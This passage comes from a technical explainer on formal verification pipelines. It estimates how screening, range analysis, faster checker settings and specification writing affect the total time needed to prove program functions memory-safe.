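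A sound test on every function the screen passes would be a true backup. For example, the pipeline could send flagged functions to the checker and the rest to range analysis, then send whatever range analysis can't prove to the checker. No unsafe function would get through, but the screen would no longer save time. If range analysis proves 80% of all functions and its failures are unrelated to the screen's flags, the pipeline takes about 299,000 seconds, compared with 210,000 without the screen. The screen sends the slow checker many safe functions that range analysis could have proved in a second. Even if the screen flagged only functions that range analysis couldn't prove, the pipeline would take about 219,000 seconds.

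### When most code is safe

If 98% of functions are safe, most of the work is proving safe functions safe, which takes 980,000 of the 1,000,000 seconds in the running example. A design that checks suspect code first doesn't reduce that work, and one that discards suspect candidates avoids at most the other 20,000 seconds, even with a perfect screen.

Designs that speed up each proof can save more time here, because they also shorten the checks on safe code. If better tools, settings and invariants cut the average check from 100 seconds to 20, the total would fall to 200,000 seconds. But the measured gains come mostly from benchmarks full of hard problems. FuSeBMC-AI can take a few seconds to choose its settings, which is longer than the typical run in the collection that Kolyakov's group studied. A team should therefore try the default tool briefly and use a selector or a language model only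 if that fails.

Checking every function also requires a specification for each one. If writing the assumptions takes a person one minute per function, the 8,840 functions that screen-then-verify skips would need another 147 hours of work, which costs far more than the machine time. Safe Rust largely avoids this work for memory safety, because the types that programmers already write serve as the specification.
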